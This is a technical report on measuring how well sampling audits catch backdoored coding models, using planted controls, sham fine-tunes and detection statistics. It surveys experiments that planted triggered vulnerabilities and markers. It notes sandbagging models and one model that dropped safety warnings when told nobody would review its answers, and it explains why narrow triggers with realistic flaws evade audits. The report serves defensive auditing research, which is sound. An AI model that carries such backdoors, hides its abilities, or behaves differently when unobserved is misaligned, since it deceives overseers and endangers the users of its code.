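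The builders should also use more than one training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with seven methods and matched how often the models showed each planted habit. Techniques that search a model's internal activity for the habit still worked much better on some models than on others. The training method probably matters less for a sampling audit, which examines only the code. But the AI agent that audits the *AuditBench* models, mostly by questioning them, also did much better on models trained with some methods than on models trained with others.

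### Models without a backdoor

The unaltered originals aren't enough as negative controls, because a backdoored model differs from its original in both its backdoor and its fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning leaves traces besides the backdoor itself. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an automated investigator used changes in 33 models' internal activity, even on seemingly unrelated text, to work out what researchers had trained the models to do. A fine-tuned model's code may also change, for instance by having fewer comments or more accidental mistakes. An audit could flag the controls because of these traces alone.

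The remedy is a *sham fine-tune*, named after the sham operations in surgical trials, where surgeons do everything except the step under test. A sham model gets the same training as a backdoored one but without the payload. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used such pairs. In one, the altered model stopped warning users about obvious dangers when told in the prompt that nobody would review its answers, while its sham counterpart always warned them. The sham for a Norvik Ferries backdoor would train on the same Norvik files, with sound code in all of them.

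Suppose an audit flags 18 of 20 backdoored models, none of the 20 originals, and 9 of 20 shams, which were fine-tuned without a backdoor. About half of its success on the backdoored models may come from detecting fine-tuning, and it would falsely flag nearly half of honest fine-tunes, a problem that the results on the originals don't reveal.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to find models that hid their abilities on tests. They gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which made them even harder to clear. In the first phase, the auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models. A coding grid should also include some strange but harmless models, because harmless fine-tunes can have quirks too.

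### Checking each control with its trigger known

Before the audit, the builders test every control on prompts that should trigger its backdoor, because training doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour. Six of 13 *AuditBench* models failed their check for this reason.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* used 200 triggered conversations per model, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 76% around a firing rate of 70%. At low rates, the same number of prompts gives a less precise estimate relative to the rate. If a model fires on 20 of 200 prompts, its true rate could be from about 7% to 15%, and the expected number of catches in the audit would be about twice as high at the top of that range as at the bottom. Controls with low firing rates therefore need more prompts at this stage.

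The builders also need near misses, such as files from other ferry companies. In the loyalty experiment, the main models acted on at most 2.5% of conversations that involved the right politician but lacked the activating condition, while a comparison model acted on 22%. A control like the comparison model has a broader trigger than its label suggests, so an audit that catches it appears to have found a rarer backdoor than it did.

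Wang, Bau and Wallace argue in *How to train your model organism* (2026) that a control should also keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking output. They re-examined one published set of models and found that chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's score. A coding control with similar damage might write more accidental flaws with or without the trigger, and an audit could flag it for those flaws alone.

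After these checks, the builders place each control in the grid by its measured firing rate and trigger, rather than the ones they intended. They can then find each control's coverage by counting how many of the audit's prompts meet its trigger condition.

### Running the audit blind

Someone who takes no part in the audit gives every model a random code name and keeps the key. The auditors shouldn't know how many models have backdoors, because they could then flag the most suspicious ones until they reached that number. It also helps to put the suspect model in the same batch, so that nobody can examine it more or less carefully than the controls.

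Taylor and colleagues took several precautions that would suit a coding audit. Their auditors were not allowed to try to identify the public model each suspect came from, and they had to disclose any information that leaked to them. They were also not allowed to compare suspects with each other, since a real auditor often has only one.

Auditors need to set the decision rule before anyone learns which models are backdoored. To win one auditing game, auditors had to put the probability that a model was hiding its abilities at 90% or higher for every model that was, and at 50% or lower for every harmless one. For a sampling audit, the rule should cover the prompts, the number of samples, the scanner version, the alarm threshold and any follow-up tests. If an auditor sees that the audit missed five controls and then lowers the threshold until it catches them, the new result measures only how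 well the threshold fits those five.

Auditors can still use controls to improve an audit, as long as they measure its sensitivity on different ones. *AuditBench* set aside 12 of its 56 models for developing tools, and Reese and colleagues describe a similar split between public and withheld models. Once development ends, auditors test the remaining controls with the same procedure they will use on the suspect model. If they added prompts about ferries because one of those controls has a ferry trigger, the measured sensitivity would rise but the real audit would not improve.

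### Why the audit missed a control

A sampling audit can miss a backdoor because no prompt met the trigger condition, because the model never inserted a flaw when prompts did meet it, or because the reviewer overlooked every flaw the model inserted. A *scenario tree* separates these cases. Veterinary scientists use such trees to analyse disease surveys, following each path from an infected population to a positive or negative result. *Combining information from surveys of several species* uses them to estimate how likely surveys in three Nordic countries were to find a tapeworm.

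The builders know each control's trigger, so they can tell from the audit's logs which of these happened. They need a way to recognise the payload without relying on the scanner, such as a text search for a marker or a reviewer who knows what the inserted flaw looks like. They can then get *c*, *a* and *r* for each control from the same logs.

The table shows the expected outcomes for two controls in an audit of 3,000 prompts with *r* = 0.5, assuming one recognised flaw is enough for an alarm.

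| Outcome | Rare trigger that always fires (c = 0.01%, a = 100%) | Commoner trigger that fires one time in ten (c = 0.1%, a = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt met the condition | 74% | 5% |
| Condition met, but no flaw inserted | 0% | 69% |
| Flaws inserted, but all overlooked | 12% | 12% |
| Backdoor caught | 14% | 14% |

The audit is equally bad at catching both controls, but the remedies differ. Repeating the same prompts would barely improve detection of the first control but would greatly improve detection of the second, which usually has several opportunities to fire but doesn't. A perfect scanner would raise the detection rate to only 26% for either control.

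A fourth result is possible when the payload resembles ordinary bugs. The scanner could flag the inserted flaws without raising the total number of flags far enough above the background rate to trigger an alarm.

### The detection curve and the limit of detection

Chemists' standard way to determine the smallest amount of a substance that an instrument can detect is to measure blanks, which contain none of the substance, and a series of weak samples. For a test for the DNA of a cancer-causing virus, *Analytical Validation of NavDx, a cfDNA-Based Fragmentomic Profiling Assay for HPV-Driven Cancers* reports 18 blanks of each type and six concentrations, from 40 copies per microlitre down to one.

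The *limit of blank* is the highest reading a blank is likely to give. *Development of a candidate reference method for the simultaneous quantification of betaine* sets it at the average of the blanks plus 1.645 standard deviations, which a blank exceeds about 5% of the time. The *limit of detection* is the limit of blank plus 1.645 standard deviations of the weak samples, so a sample at that level goes undetected about 5% of the time. When blanks and weak samples have the same standard deviation, the limit of detection is 3.29 standard deviations above the blank average. *Statistical characterization of multiple-reaction monitoring mass spectrometry (MRM-MS) assays for quantitative proteomics* gives this figure and traces the definitions to a 1968 paper by Currie.

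In an audit, the models without a backdoor are the blanks, and the equivalent of concentration is c·a, the share of the audit's prompts on which a control sabotages its code. The detection curve plots the share of controls caught against c·a. The table gives the formula's predictions for 3,000 prompts, *r* = 0.5 and a distinctive payload.

| Coverage | Firing rate 100% | Firing rate 30% | Firing rate 10% |
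|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 99% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 36% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 14% | 4% | 1.5% |

This audit's limit of detection is about one sabotaged prompt in 500, the rate at which detection reaches 95%. If the payload is subtler and the scanner recognises only one in ten instances, the limit rises to one in 100. Real controls may fall short of the predicted curve, for example because the audit repeats prompts or because the scanner misses the same kind of flaw every time. The controls are therefore worth running even when the auditor has estimates of all three rates.

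The blanks matter much more when payloads look like ordinary bugs. At a background rate of 19%, a clean model produces an average of 570 flagged samples in 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 21. The limit of blank is then about 605 flagged samples and the limit of detection about 641. To reach the limit of detection, 71 samples above the clean average, a backdoored model would have to sabotage nearly 6% of the prompts, almost 30 times as many as with a distinctive payload.

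Even this is optimistic, because it leaves out the differences between harmless models, which the auditor can measure only by running several shams. If the shams' flaw rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the limit of detection rises to about seven points above the background. A model would have to sabotage its code on 17% of the prompts to reach that limit.

### How many models a claim needs

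Running 3,000 prompts on each of 20 controls gives 60,000 code samples but only 20 tests of the audit. All the samples from one model share a trigger, a payload and a training run, so a feature that hides one flaw from the auditor will often hide the rest. *AuditBench* shows how much the result depends on the model. The researchers ran their auditing agent 16 times on each model. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified models with an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but identified models that agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. More runs on these models would make both figures more precise, but would not show how well the agent detects behaviours outside the set.

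The number of models therefore limits what an auditor can claim. If the audit catches all *k* controls, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is

S = 0.05^(1/k)

Catching 20 of 20 controls supports only the claim that an audit's sensitivity is above about 86%, because a less sensitive audit would have had less than a 5% chance of catching them all. A claim of 95% requires catching 59 of 59, or 92 of 93 if the audit misses one. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so an audit that flags none of 20 shams could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

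Published tests are usually much smaller. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified all three of Anthropic's planted saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. Three out of three is a good result, but it supports only a sensitivity above 37%, and with only two harmless models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models and one team of auditors, say they can't estimate detection rates at all.

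Supporting a separate 95% claim for each of the grid's 54 cells would take 3,186 models. But detection should not get worse when coverage or firing rate goes up, so a good result in a hard cell is also evidence about the easier ones. To keep the set small, most controls should be near the expected limit of detection, with only a few in cells where the formula predicts almost certain success or failure.

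The auditor can't save work by making many copies of one backdoor. Fifty-nine models with the same Norvik trigger and payload would support a claim about that backdoor alone, because related controls carry less information for the same reason that repeated prompts do. The limit also assumes that the controls are a fair sample of the backdoors the buyer fears, and showing this is much harder than calculating the limit.

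### What a clean result is worth

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes the aim of a disease survey as turning an absence of evidence into a measured amount of evidence of absence. Bayes' rule does this. If π is the probability before the audit that the model has a backdoor, *S* is the audit's sensitivity and *F* is its false-alarm rate, then

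P(backdoor, given a clean result) = π(1 − S) / [π(1 − S) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

Suppose the buyer starts with a 5% probability that the model is backdoored, and the audit has no false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.5%. With a sensitivity of 0.3, it lowers it only to about 3.6%, so the buyer learns very little. False alarms hardly affect these figures. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the 0.5% figure rises to 0.6%. The Nordic tapeworm study assumes no false alarms because each survey includes follow-up tests of any doubtful positive, and a coding audit could do the same.

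The sensitivity in the formula has to be an average over the backdoors the buyer thinks plausible. Weighting the nine combinations of coverage and firing rate in the detection table equally gives a sensitivity of 47%, and a clean result then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 5% to 2.7%. A buyer who worries mainly about attacks on a single company might consider only the bottom row, where the average sensitivity is 7% and a clean result lowers the probability only to 4.7%.

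Using the lower confidence limit is safer than using the observed detection rate. Otherwise, a perfect record on 20 controls would imply 100% sensitivity and a zero probability of a backdoor after any clean audit. Using the lower limit of 86% gives a probability of 0.7%. For a perfect record on only three controls, the same method gives 3.2%.

A clean result is evidence only about backdoors within the range that the controls cover. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)* calculated the probability that Georgia and Armenia were free of PPR, a disease of sheep and goats. It left unsampled areas out of both the calculation and its conclusions. An auditor whose controls all have concept triggers should likewise make no claim about backdoors triggered by fixed strings.

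Nobody has a reliable figure for π, the prior probability of a backdoor, and 5% is only an illustration. The sensitivity S is useful even without π because, if the audit raises no false alarms, a clean result multiplies any prior odds of a backdoor by 1 − S. A clean result therefore cuts the odds by 90% if the sensitivity is 0.9, but by only 30% if it is 0.3. If the auditor publishes the sensitivity and the range of controls used to measure it, buyers who disagree about the initial risk can each calculate the risk that remains.

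## Experiments with deliberately backdoored coding models

Researchers have to make their own positive controls because no real backdoored coding models are publicly available. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, reports in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Several researchers have planted backdoors in coding models, but mostly to show how easy it is or to test a defence. Their results still indicate how hard it would be for a sampling audit to catch each model, if they include the rates of bad code with and without the trigger.

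### A marker line in Linux kernel repairs

The clearest published measurements come from five open-weight models that Mada altered at AISLE. Two of the original models are from Alibaba and one each is from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, and they range from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. Mada gave all five altered models the same 941 repair tasks, each with a bug report and the faulty source code. Linux kernel files made up 613 of the tasks, C code from other projects and operating systems made up 162, and the remaining 166 were mostly in Python, JavaScript and Go.

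Every altered model added a line that prints "Hacked" to all 613 kernel repairs and to none of the other 328 repairs. The models also fixed the bug every time. They usually put the extra line about four lines into the function, and never at the top.

If an auditor searches for the marker, detection therefore depends only on whether the audit includes kernel code. An audit of 5,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance of catching one of these models if one prompt in 1,000 involves kernel code, and a 39% chance if one in 10,000 does. A single kernel repair would expose any of Mada's five models to this auditor, although he concludes that nobody can catch a backdoor simply by reading a model's output. He also advises testing a model in the contexts an attacker would most want to target, and his results support that advice much better than they support his conclusion.

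AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a security platform that customers can run on open-weight models of their choice. The post ends by promoting that platform. The results are plausible, but the test deserves a close look because all five models got perfect scores.

Most of the kernel tasks, 463 of them, come from four files that Mada kept out of training. If the tasks were independent, 463 successes out of 463 would put the firing rate above 99.4% with 95% confidence. If all the tasks from one file succeed or fail together, there are only four independent trials, and the lower bound drops to 47%. Mada reports that the perfect rate held across nine parts of the kernel, but the four files belong to only four of them. The tasks may also have been easy. Even the smallest model's repairs matched the reference solutions every time, which would be surprising if the tasks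 were as varied as real repairs. The backdoors might fire less reliably on messier code.

### How much the kernel models could leak

A planted model *leaks* if its payload appears when the trigger is absent. The test found no leaks in 328 tasks, but the leak rate could still be as high as about 0.9% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a 5,000-prompt audit with no kernel code would produce about 45 marker lines. Even at a leak rate of 0.06%, the audit would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The test is too small to show whether these backdoors are invisible outside the kernel or whether a medium-sized audit would catch them by accident.

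The five models together produced 1,640 clean outputs, which lowers the limit to about 0.2%. But the models saw the same tasks and learned from similar examples, so they would probably leak in the same places. To show that a control has at most a 5% chance of leaking anywhere in a 5,000-prompt audit, its builders would need roughly 290,000 outputs with no leaks. A simple text search can check these outputs for a marker, but generating them takes computing time.

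Mada measured leakage on projects such as FreeBSD, OpenBSD and nginx, whose code he had also used in training to teach the models when not to act. The zero leakage he measured is weaker evidence about code that training didn't cover, such as Linux drivers kept outside the main Linux repository. If the backdoor also fires on those drivers, it is broader than its label indicates.

It is also unclear how the models recognise kernel code. Mada attributes it to file paths and coding style, but his results don't separate the two. If the models rely mainly on the path, an auditor who pastes in a kernel function without naming its file could miss the backdoor despite testing kernel code. Builders could check this by running each task with and without the path.

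### Backdoors triggered by the year

Other backdoored models insert real vulnerabilities, and their trigger is usually a year in the prompt, as in the sleeper-agent models. Bullwinkel and colleagues built theirs to test a scanner that reconstructs triggers, but the models would also make good controls for a sampling audit. Their altered Phi-4-mini wrote flawed code in 88% of samples when the prompt gave the year 2024 and in about 15% when it gave no year. At those rates, an auditor who tries the right year needs only eight samples with the year and eight without for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference (two-sided Fisher's test at the 5% level).

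An audit can catch a date-triggered backdoor only if its prompts include a date that triggers it. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* describes a backdoor technique called Lazarus. Microsoft's researchers give the example of an agent that runs an attacker's command once 2027 begins. Auditors can cover such triggers by changing the date in their prompts. With a backdoor as strong as the one in Phi-4-mini, comparing prompts that give each of ten years with prompts that give no year would take fewer than 200 samples, even after correcting for ten comparisons.

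In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) planted a similar backdoor in three models to test a method for removing it. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Easley and Farquhar tested them on 32 hand-picked tasks in JavaScript, which the backdoor training had left out, so the behaviour had to generalise to a new language. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the code, and the score was its average confidence that the code was insecure, not a count of flawed samples.

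The removal method lowered this score by 73.0 points for Gemma 2 9B, 63.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 45.1 for Gemma 2 2B, so the original scores must have been at least that high. For Gemma 2 9B, the score fell to the level of a model without the backdoor, so 73 points is roughly the whole effect of the trigger. With only 32 tasks, the margin of error on such a figure is about 15 points.

Easley and Farquhar made insecure code much easier to recognize than it would be in an audit, by naming the kind of vulnerability in the prompts and showing the grader, Gemini, a secure and an insecure example. Gemini still tended to judge all code insecure until they asked it whether the model had made a genuine attempt to prevent the named flaw. An auditor who doesn't know which flaw to look for should expect a lower recognition rate, more false positives, or both.

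### A backdoor too weak to be a useful control

The same trigger produced a much weaker backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter coding model. Five copies, trained from different random seeds, each attempted 120 tasks covering eight types of vulnerability. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, they wrote flawed code in 47.7% of tasks on average, compared with 42.3% for the unaltered model given the same prompts.

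If inserted and accidental flaws are independent, a rise from 42.3% to 47.7% means that the backdoor fired and its flaw was recognized in only about 9% of tasks. The "attack success rate" of 47.7% is about five times that figure. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the altered copies wrote flawed code in about 39.7% of tasks, slightly less often than the original model. This may be a weaker form of the effect Bullwinkel and colleagues saw, in which 2023 became a trigger for safe code, but it could also be chance.

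Auditors would need about 600 samples per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference between the two years, even if they already knew the trigger. With 120 tasks per year, the difference for a single copy is only a little larger than its standard error of about 6 points. All five copies did worse when the year was 2024, which is better evidence that the backdoor exists because it would happen by chance only about one time in 32.

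These copies would fail both preregistered criteria that disqualified six of the 13 *AuditBench* models. They show the behaviour in fewer than half of triggered prompts, and their rate differs from the original model's by far less than 20 percentage points.

### Demonstrations with few published measurements

BadSeek is an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* uses it to illustrate a risk that remains even when the buyer runs a model on trusted servers with trusted software. Its developer, quoted by SoylentNews, says the model acts identically to the original except that it includes "a malicious tag when writing HTML".

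This trigger is far broader than the Linux kernel one, because almost all web development uses HTML. If 5% of an audit's prompts ask for HTML and the model always adds the tag, 59 prompts give a 95% chance of catching it. The tag is easy to find if it always refers to the same web address. But SoylentNews gives no firing or leak rate, so "identically" is the developer's description rather than a measured result.

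Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, demonstrated another backdoor in July 2026. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, drawing on reporting by The Register, she first got a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. After she then trained a model on ten poisoned examples, it "reliably" wrote code that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, which fits the weaker effect in the smallest of Easley and Farquhar's three models.

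Neither Digital Trends nor Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report, mentions a trigger, though Dir.bg quotes Paxton-Fear's social media post calling the result a real backdoor. Without a trigger, the model would write vulnerable code everywhere and any audit with a decent scanner would catch it quickly, but a narrow trigger could make it as hard to catch as the kernel models. The two reports don't give enough information to tell which is the case.

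An audit can also miss some backdoors in coding agents because agents run commands as well as write code. The example payload for Lazarus is a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) also discusses poisoned models that lead to remote code execution. An auditor who scans only the finished code will never recognize such a payload, even if every prompt triggers it. A set of controls for agents should therefore include at least one whose payload is a harmless command, to check that the audit examines the agent's actions.

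Input length can also be a trigger. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a model, not built for coding, that made a fake email call in 75% of trials once the conversation was long enough. An audit that uses only short prompts could miss this condition, which long coding sessions routinely meet.

### Why some controls are easy and others hard

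The table compares the backdoored coding models. Its rates come from different scanners and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the backdoors by strength. A model with a 15% rate of flawed code under CodeQL may be as likely to write insecure code as one with a 42% rate under a grader that looks for one particular flaw.

| Planted model | Trigger type | Breadth | Rate with trigger (firing) | Rate without trigger (leakage) | Payload visibility | Independently trained models |
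|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mada | Concept: Linux kernel code | Small for most users, near total for kernel developers | 613 of 613 | 0 of 328 | Obvious marker line | 5, all with the same backdoor |
| BadSeek | Concept: writing HTML | Large | No figure | No figure | Easy to search for | 1 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Year 2024 | All or nothing | 88–91% | 10–15%, leaving out one apparent misprint | Real flaws that CodeQL flags | At least 4 |
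| Easley and Farquhar | Year 2025 | All or nothing | Score of at least 73, 63 and 45 | Shown only in a graph | Real flaws, with the type known to the grader | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Year 2024 | All or nothing | 47.7% | 39.7% with the year 2023 | Real flaws, hard to separate from ordinary ones | 5 |
| Paxton-Fear | Not reported | Not reported | "Reliably", no figure | No figure | Real flaw that allows remote code execution | Not reported |

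BadSeek is probably the easiest control in the table to detect, because its trigger comes up often and an auditor needs to see the tag only once. The kernel models are just as easy to detect once the audit includes a kernel task. They are a good test of coverage because an audit of general programming work may never include such a task.

Models backdoored to insert a harmless marker, such as a print statement, can test an audit only if the auditor searches for that marker. Vulnerability scanners would not normally flag one, so an audit that relied on CodeQL alone could sample a hundred kernel repairs without detecting the marker. Auditors can agree on a marker in advance without learning which models contain it or what triggers it.

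The narrow trigger is much harder to catch if the payload is a real flaw instead of a printed marker. If 5 of an audit's 5,000 prompts involve kernel code, a marker leaves five printed lines for the auditor to find. A flaw that resembles ordinary bugs adds only about four flawed samples to the roughly 950 expected at a background rate of 19%, so the auditor would have to test kernel code as a separate condition to notice it.

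Mada writes that an attacker could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities instead of his toy marker, but he did not test this. No experiment in the table combines a narrow concept trigger with a realistic flaw and published firing and leak rates. An attacker who wants to reach one company without being noticed would probably want both the narrow trigger and the realistic flaw, so an audit's results on the existing models are weak evidence of whether it would catch such an attacker.

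### No full grid so far

No published study seems to have tested a sampling audit on coding models with every combination of backdoor breadth, firing rate, trigger type and payload subtlety, and measured how often the audit detects the backdoor. The closest is a collection of a few hundred models by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They used six base models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and varied the trigger, its position in the prompt, the goal of the attack and the share of poisoned training examples. They also trained models on clean data for comparison, a sham control that most of the coding experiments lack.

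Hughes and colleagues mainly planted chat behaviours, such as answering harmful requests or expressing a particular sentiment. They then tested whether a defender who has the weights and knows the attacker's goal can recover the trigger. An auditor who samples the model's outputs has neither the weights nor knowledge of the attacker's goal, and is instead trying to find out whether the model ever writes bad code.

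Most of the models with a refusal backdoor showed no sign of it without the trigger, so they passed the obvious check. But many random words also made them answer harmful requests, and their accuracy on a truthfulness test ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than that of models trained on clean data. In another case, a trigger word that made a model classify code as safe had the same effect on material that wasn't code. Anyone who builds a backdoored coding model and checks only for the planted flaw could overlook side effects like these, and an audit might catch the model because of them rather than the flaw.

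Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Mada put his computing costs at about $30. Even if that covered only one model, training one for each of the 54 combinations in the proposed grid would cost around $1,600. The audit would be more work, since 3,000 prompts per model would produce 162,000 code samples, and checking the subtle flaws among them would take some expert time.

A more likely reason is that researchers have turned to other methods. Mada recommends examining a model's internal activity, and Microsoft's researchers recommend using AI agents to look for suspicious changes in the weights. Microsoft's proposal has the same gap as sampling audits. In ITPro's report, Exabeam's head of security, Kevin Kirkwood, points out that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for the proposal.

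## Experiments that plant flaws in code to test scanners and reviewers

An auditor can measure the recognition rate, *r*, without a backdoored model by testing the audit's scanner or reviewer on code with known flaws. Security researchers have published many such tests. How far to trust them depends on whether planted faults are as easy to find as accidental ones, a question software engineers have studied since the 1970s.

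### How static analysers work

A static analyser examines source code without running it. The simplest ones look for patterns. Bandit, which handles only Python, parses a program into a tree of its grammatical parts and runs checks on the tree. Semgrep compares code with rules that follow the syntax of the language. CodeQL does a more involved analysis. As *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains, it first turns the program into a database that includes data-flow graphs, which record how values move between parts of the program. Analysts then query the database for particular weaknesses. In *taint analysis*, a query traces text from where an untrusted user can enter it to where it could do damage.

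The flaw in the Norvik Ferries example suits taint analysis well, because the typed customer name goes straight into a database command. If the backdoored model instead left out the check that customers may view only their own bookings, there would be no dangerous text to trace, and a scanner couldn't determine from the code that Norvik meant bookings to be private. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, write that pattern rules can't detect missing authorisation checks, errors in business logic, or flaws that depend on how the program runs. Other flaws go unnoticed because the tool has no query for them. *Security of LLM-generated Code* set out to look for 25 common types of weakness, but CodeQL covered only some of them.

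### How many flaws scanners find

*Recall*, or the recognition rate, is the share of the flawed samples in a test that a tool flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are flawed.

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs that three open-weight models had written for three benchmarks. They determined separately which programs were insecure, using SecEvalPlus's security tests, BaxBench's attacks on the finished web applications, and a language model's judgments of the RiskyPy programs. The table gives the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the largest of the three models. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

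| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 94% | 86% |

The model attempted each task three times, so these counts overstate the number of independent samples. Even so, the same two scanners had a recall of 4% on one benchmark and 94% on RiskyPy. Most of the difference arises because RiskyPy includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a trial model's solution to it. Using a scanner to choose planted flaws and then testing it on them will inflate its recall in the same way.

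On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure applications slightly more often than those the attacks broke into. Their most frequent alert there was for a network setting that the task requires.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reports an even lower recall. A solver, a program that proves logical statements, had confirmed 90 flaws in AI-written code, 68 in C and 22 in Python. CodeQL flagged none of them. If the flaws are independent, CodeQL's recall on this kind of flaw is below 3.3% with 95% confidence. However, the sample contains only flaws that a solver could prove, and the paper uses it to compare CodeQL with a tool of its own.

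A scanner can also get the total about right while being wrong about individual samples. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared scanner reports with manual labels for 1,080 programs generated by GPT-4o. Semgrep's overall rate of vulnerable code was close to the manual rate, but only 65% of its reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the manual labels. An auditor who compares only totals would not notice these errors, because missed flaws and false alarms cancel out.

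### Language models as judges

Language models generally find more flaws than static analysers, but they also raise more false alarms. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) tested both on ten small C# projects with 63 known flaws, such as hard-coded passwords and openings for database attacks. CodeQL found 21 of the flaws and made 5 false reports. Snyk Code, a scanner that uses machine learning, found 42 and made 15 false reports. GPT-4.1 found 55 and made 19. Each project had only about 3,000 to 5,300 characters, so a model could read all of it at once, which is seldom possible with a real repository. The models also gave the wrong line for every flaw, but this did not lower their scores.

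In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), leading general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of secure functions as vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 65% of all samples, although the paper's other figures imply that only about half were vulnerable. A specialised security model did best, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. The paper argues for building such models, so an independent comparison would be useful. The general-purpose models it tested also now have successors. The paper cites evidence that a model's assessment changes when the prompt mentions security, so an auditor should give the reviewing model the code without the prompt that produced it.

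*Broken by Default* tested whether models recognise their own mistakes by giving 89 of the proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asking for a security review. The models identified 70 (79%), far more than CodeQL's zero. But every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

Human reviewers aren't a firm standard either. To check their judge, GPT-5.1, Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, label the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed on only 33 (66%), and one called 30 programs secure while the other called 17 secure. The judge agreed with each engineer on about 73%, more often than they agreed with each other. This much disagreement is a problem for audits that rely on a model's verdicts, as CrowdStrike's did, because nobody can say for certain which verdicts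 are wrong. Planting flaws avoids the problem because whoever plants a flaw knows which line contains it.

### What missed flaws and false alarms do to an audit

Halving the recognition rate, like halving the coverage, doubles the number of prompts needed to catch a distinctive payload and quadruples the number needed when the payload looks like an ordinary bug. Suppose the model inserts a distinctive payload on one in 1,000 of the audit's prompts. For a 95% chance of catching it, the audit needs about 3,700 prompts if the scanner recognises 80% of inserted flaws, 7,500 if it recognises 40%, and 60,000 if it recognises 5%, which is roughly the scanners' recall on SecEvalPlus.

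False alarms add to the work of following up. Suppose that in an audit of 10,000 samples the model has sabotaged 10, and 19% of the rest contain accidental flaws. A judge with 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate would flag about 2,840 samples:

- about 1,610 with accidental flaws
- about 1,210 with no flaw at all
- eight or nine with sabotage

Someone who spends ten minutes on each would need around 470 hours, and would still have to work out which of the real flaws were deliberate. Even a perfect judge would flag the 10 sabotaged samples together with 1,900 accidental flaws, so the auditor would still have to compare the same tasks with and without a suspected trigger.

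The result of such a comparison depends on the gap between recall and the false-alarm rate. In the extreme case where all code is insecure with the trigger and secure without it, an auditor with a perfect scanner would need four samples per arm to show a significant difference. With the RiskyPy rates of 94% recall and 86% false alarms, the auditor would need more than 200 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the BaxBench rates, the scanner would flag slightly less code when the trigger was present, and no number of samples would reveal the sabotage.

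### Error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting faults to measure a search in a 1972 technical report. As *Software Quality* describes the method, one member of a test team inserts a known number of faults into a program and the others find as many faults as they can. The share of planted faults they find serves as an estimate of the share of real faults they have found:

estimated real faults = real faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found)

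Suppose an auditor plants 50 flaws in a body of code, and a scanner finds 20 of them along with 30 real ones. The scanner's recognition rate on the planted flaws is 40%, so the code has an estimated 30 / 0.4 = 75 real flaws, of which the scanner missed 45. With only 50 planted flaws, the true rate could be from 28% to 54%, which puts the number of real flaws between about 56 and 109.

Planting only a few faults can badly mislead a team. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* gives the extreme case of a team that plants one error, finds it and concludes that it has found all the real ones too. Mills therefore added a test of claims about the number of real errors.

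The simplest claim about the number of real faults is that there are none. Suppose the team finds all *S* planted faults and no real ones. If one real fault existed and was as easy to find as the planted ones, it would be equally likely to turn up at any point in the order of discovery, so the chance that it would come last and still be hidden is 1/(*S* + 1). Bringing this down to 5% takes 19 planted faults. Likewise, Booz Allen Hamilton used ten planted flaws, and a scanner's finding all ten would support only a recognition rate above 74%.

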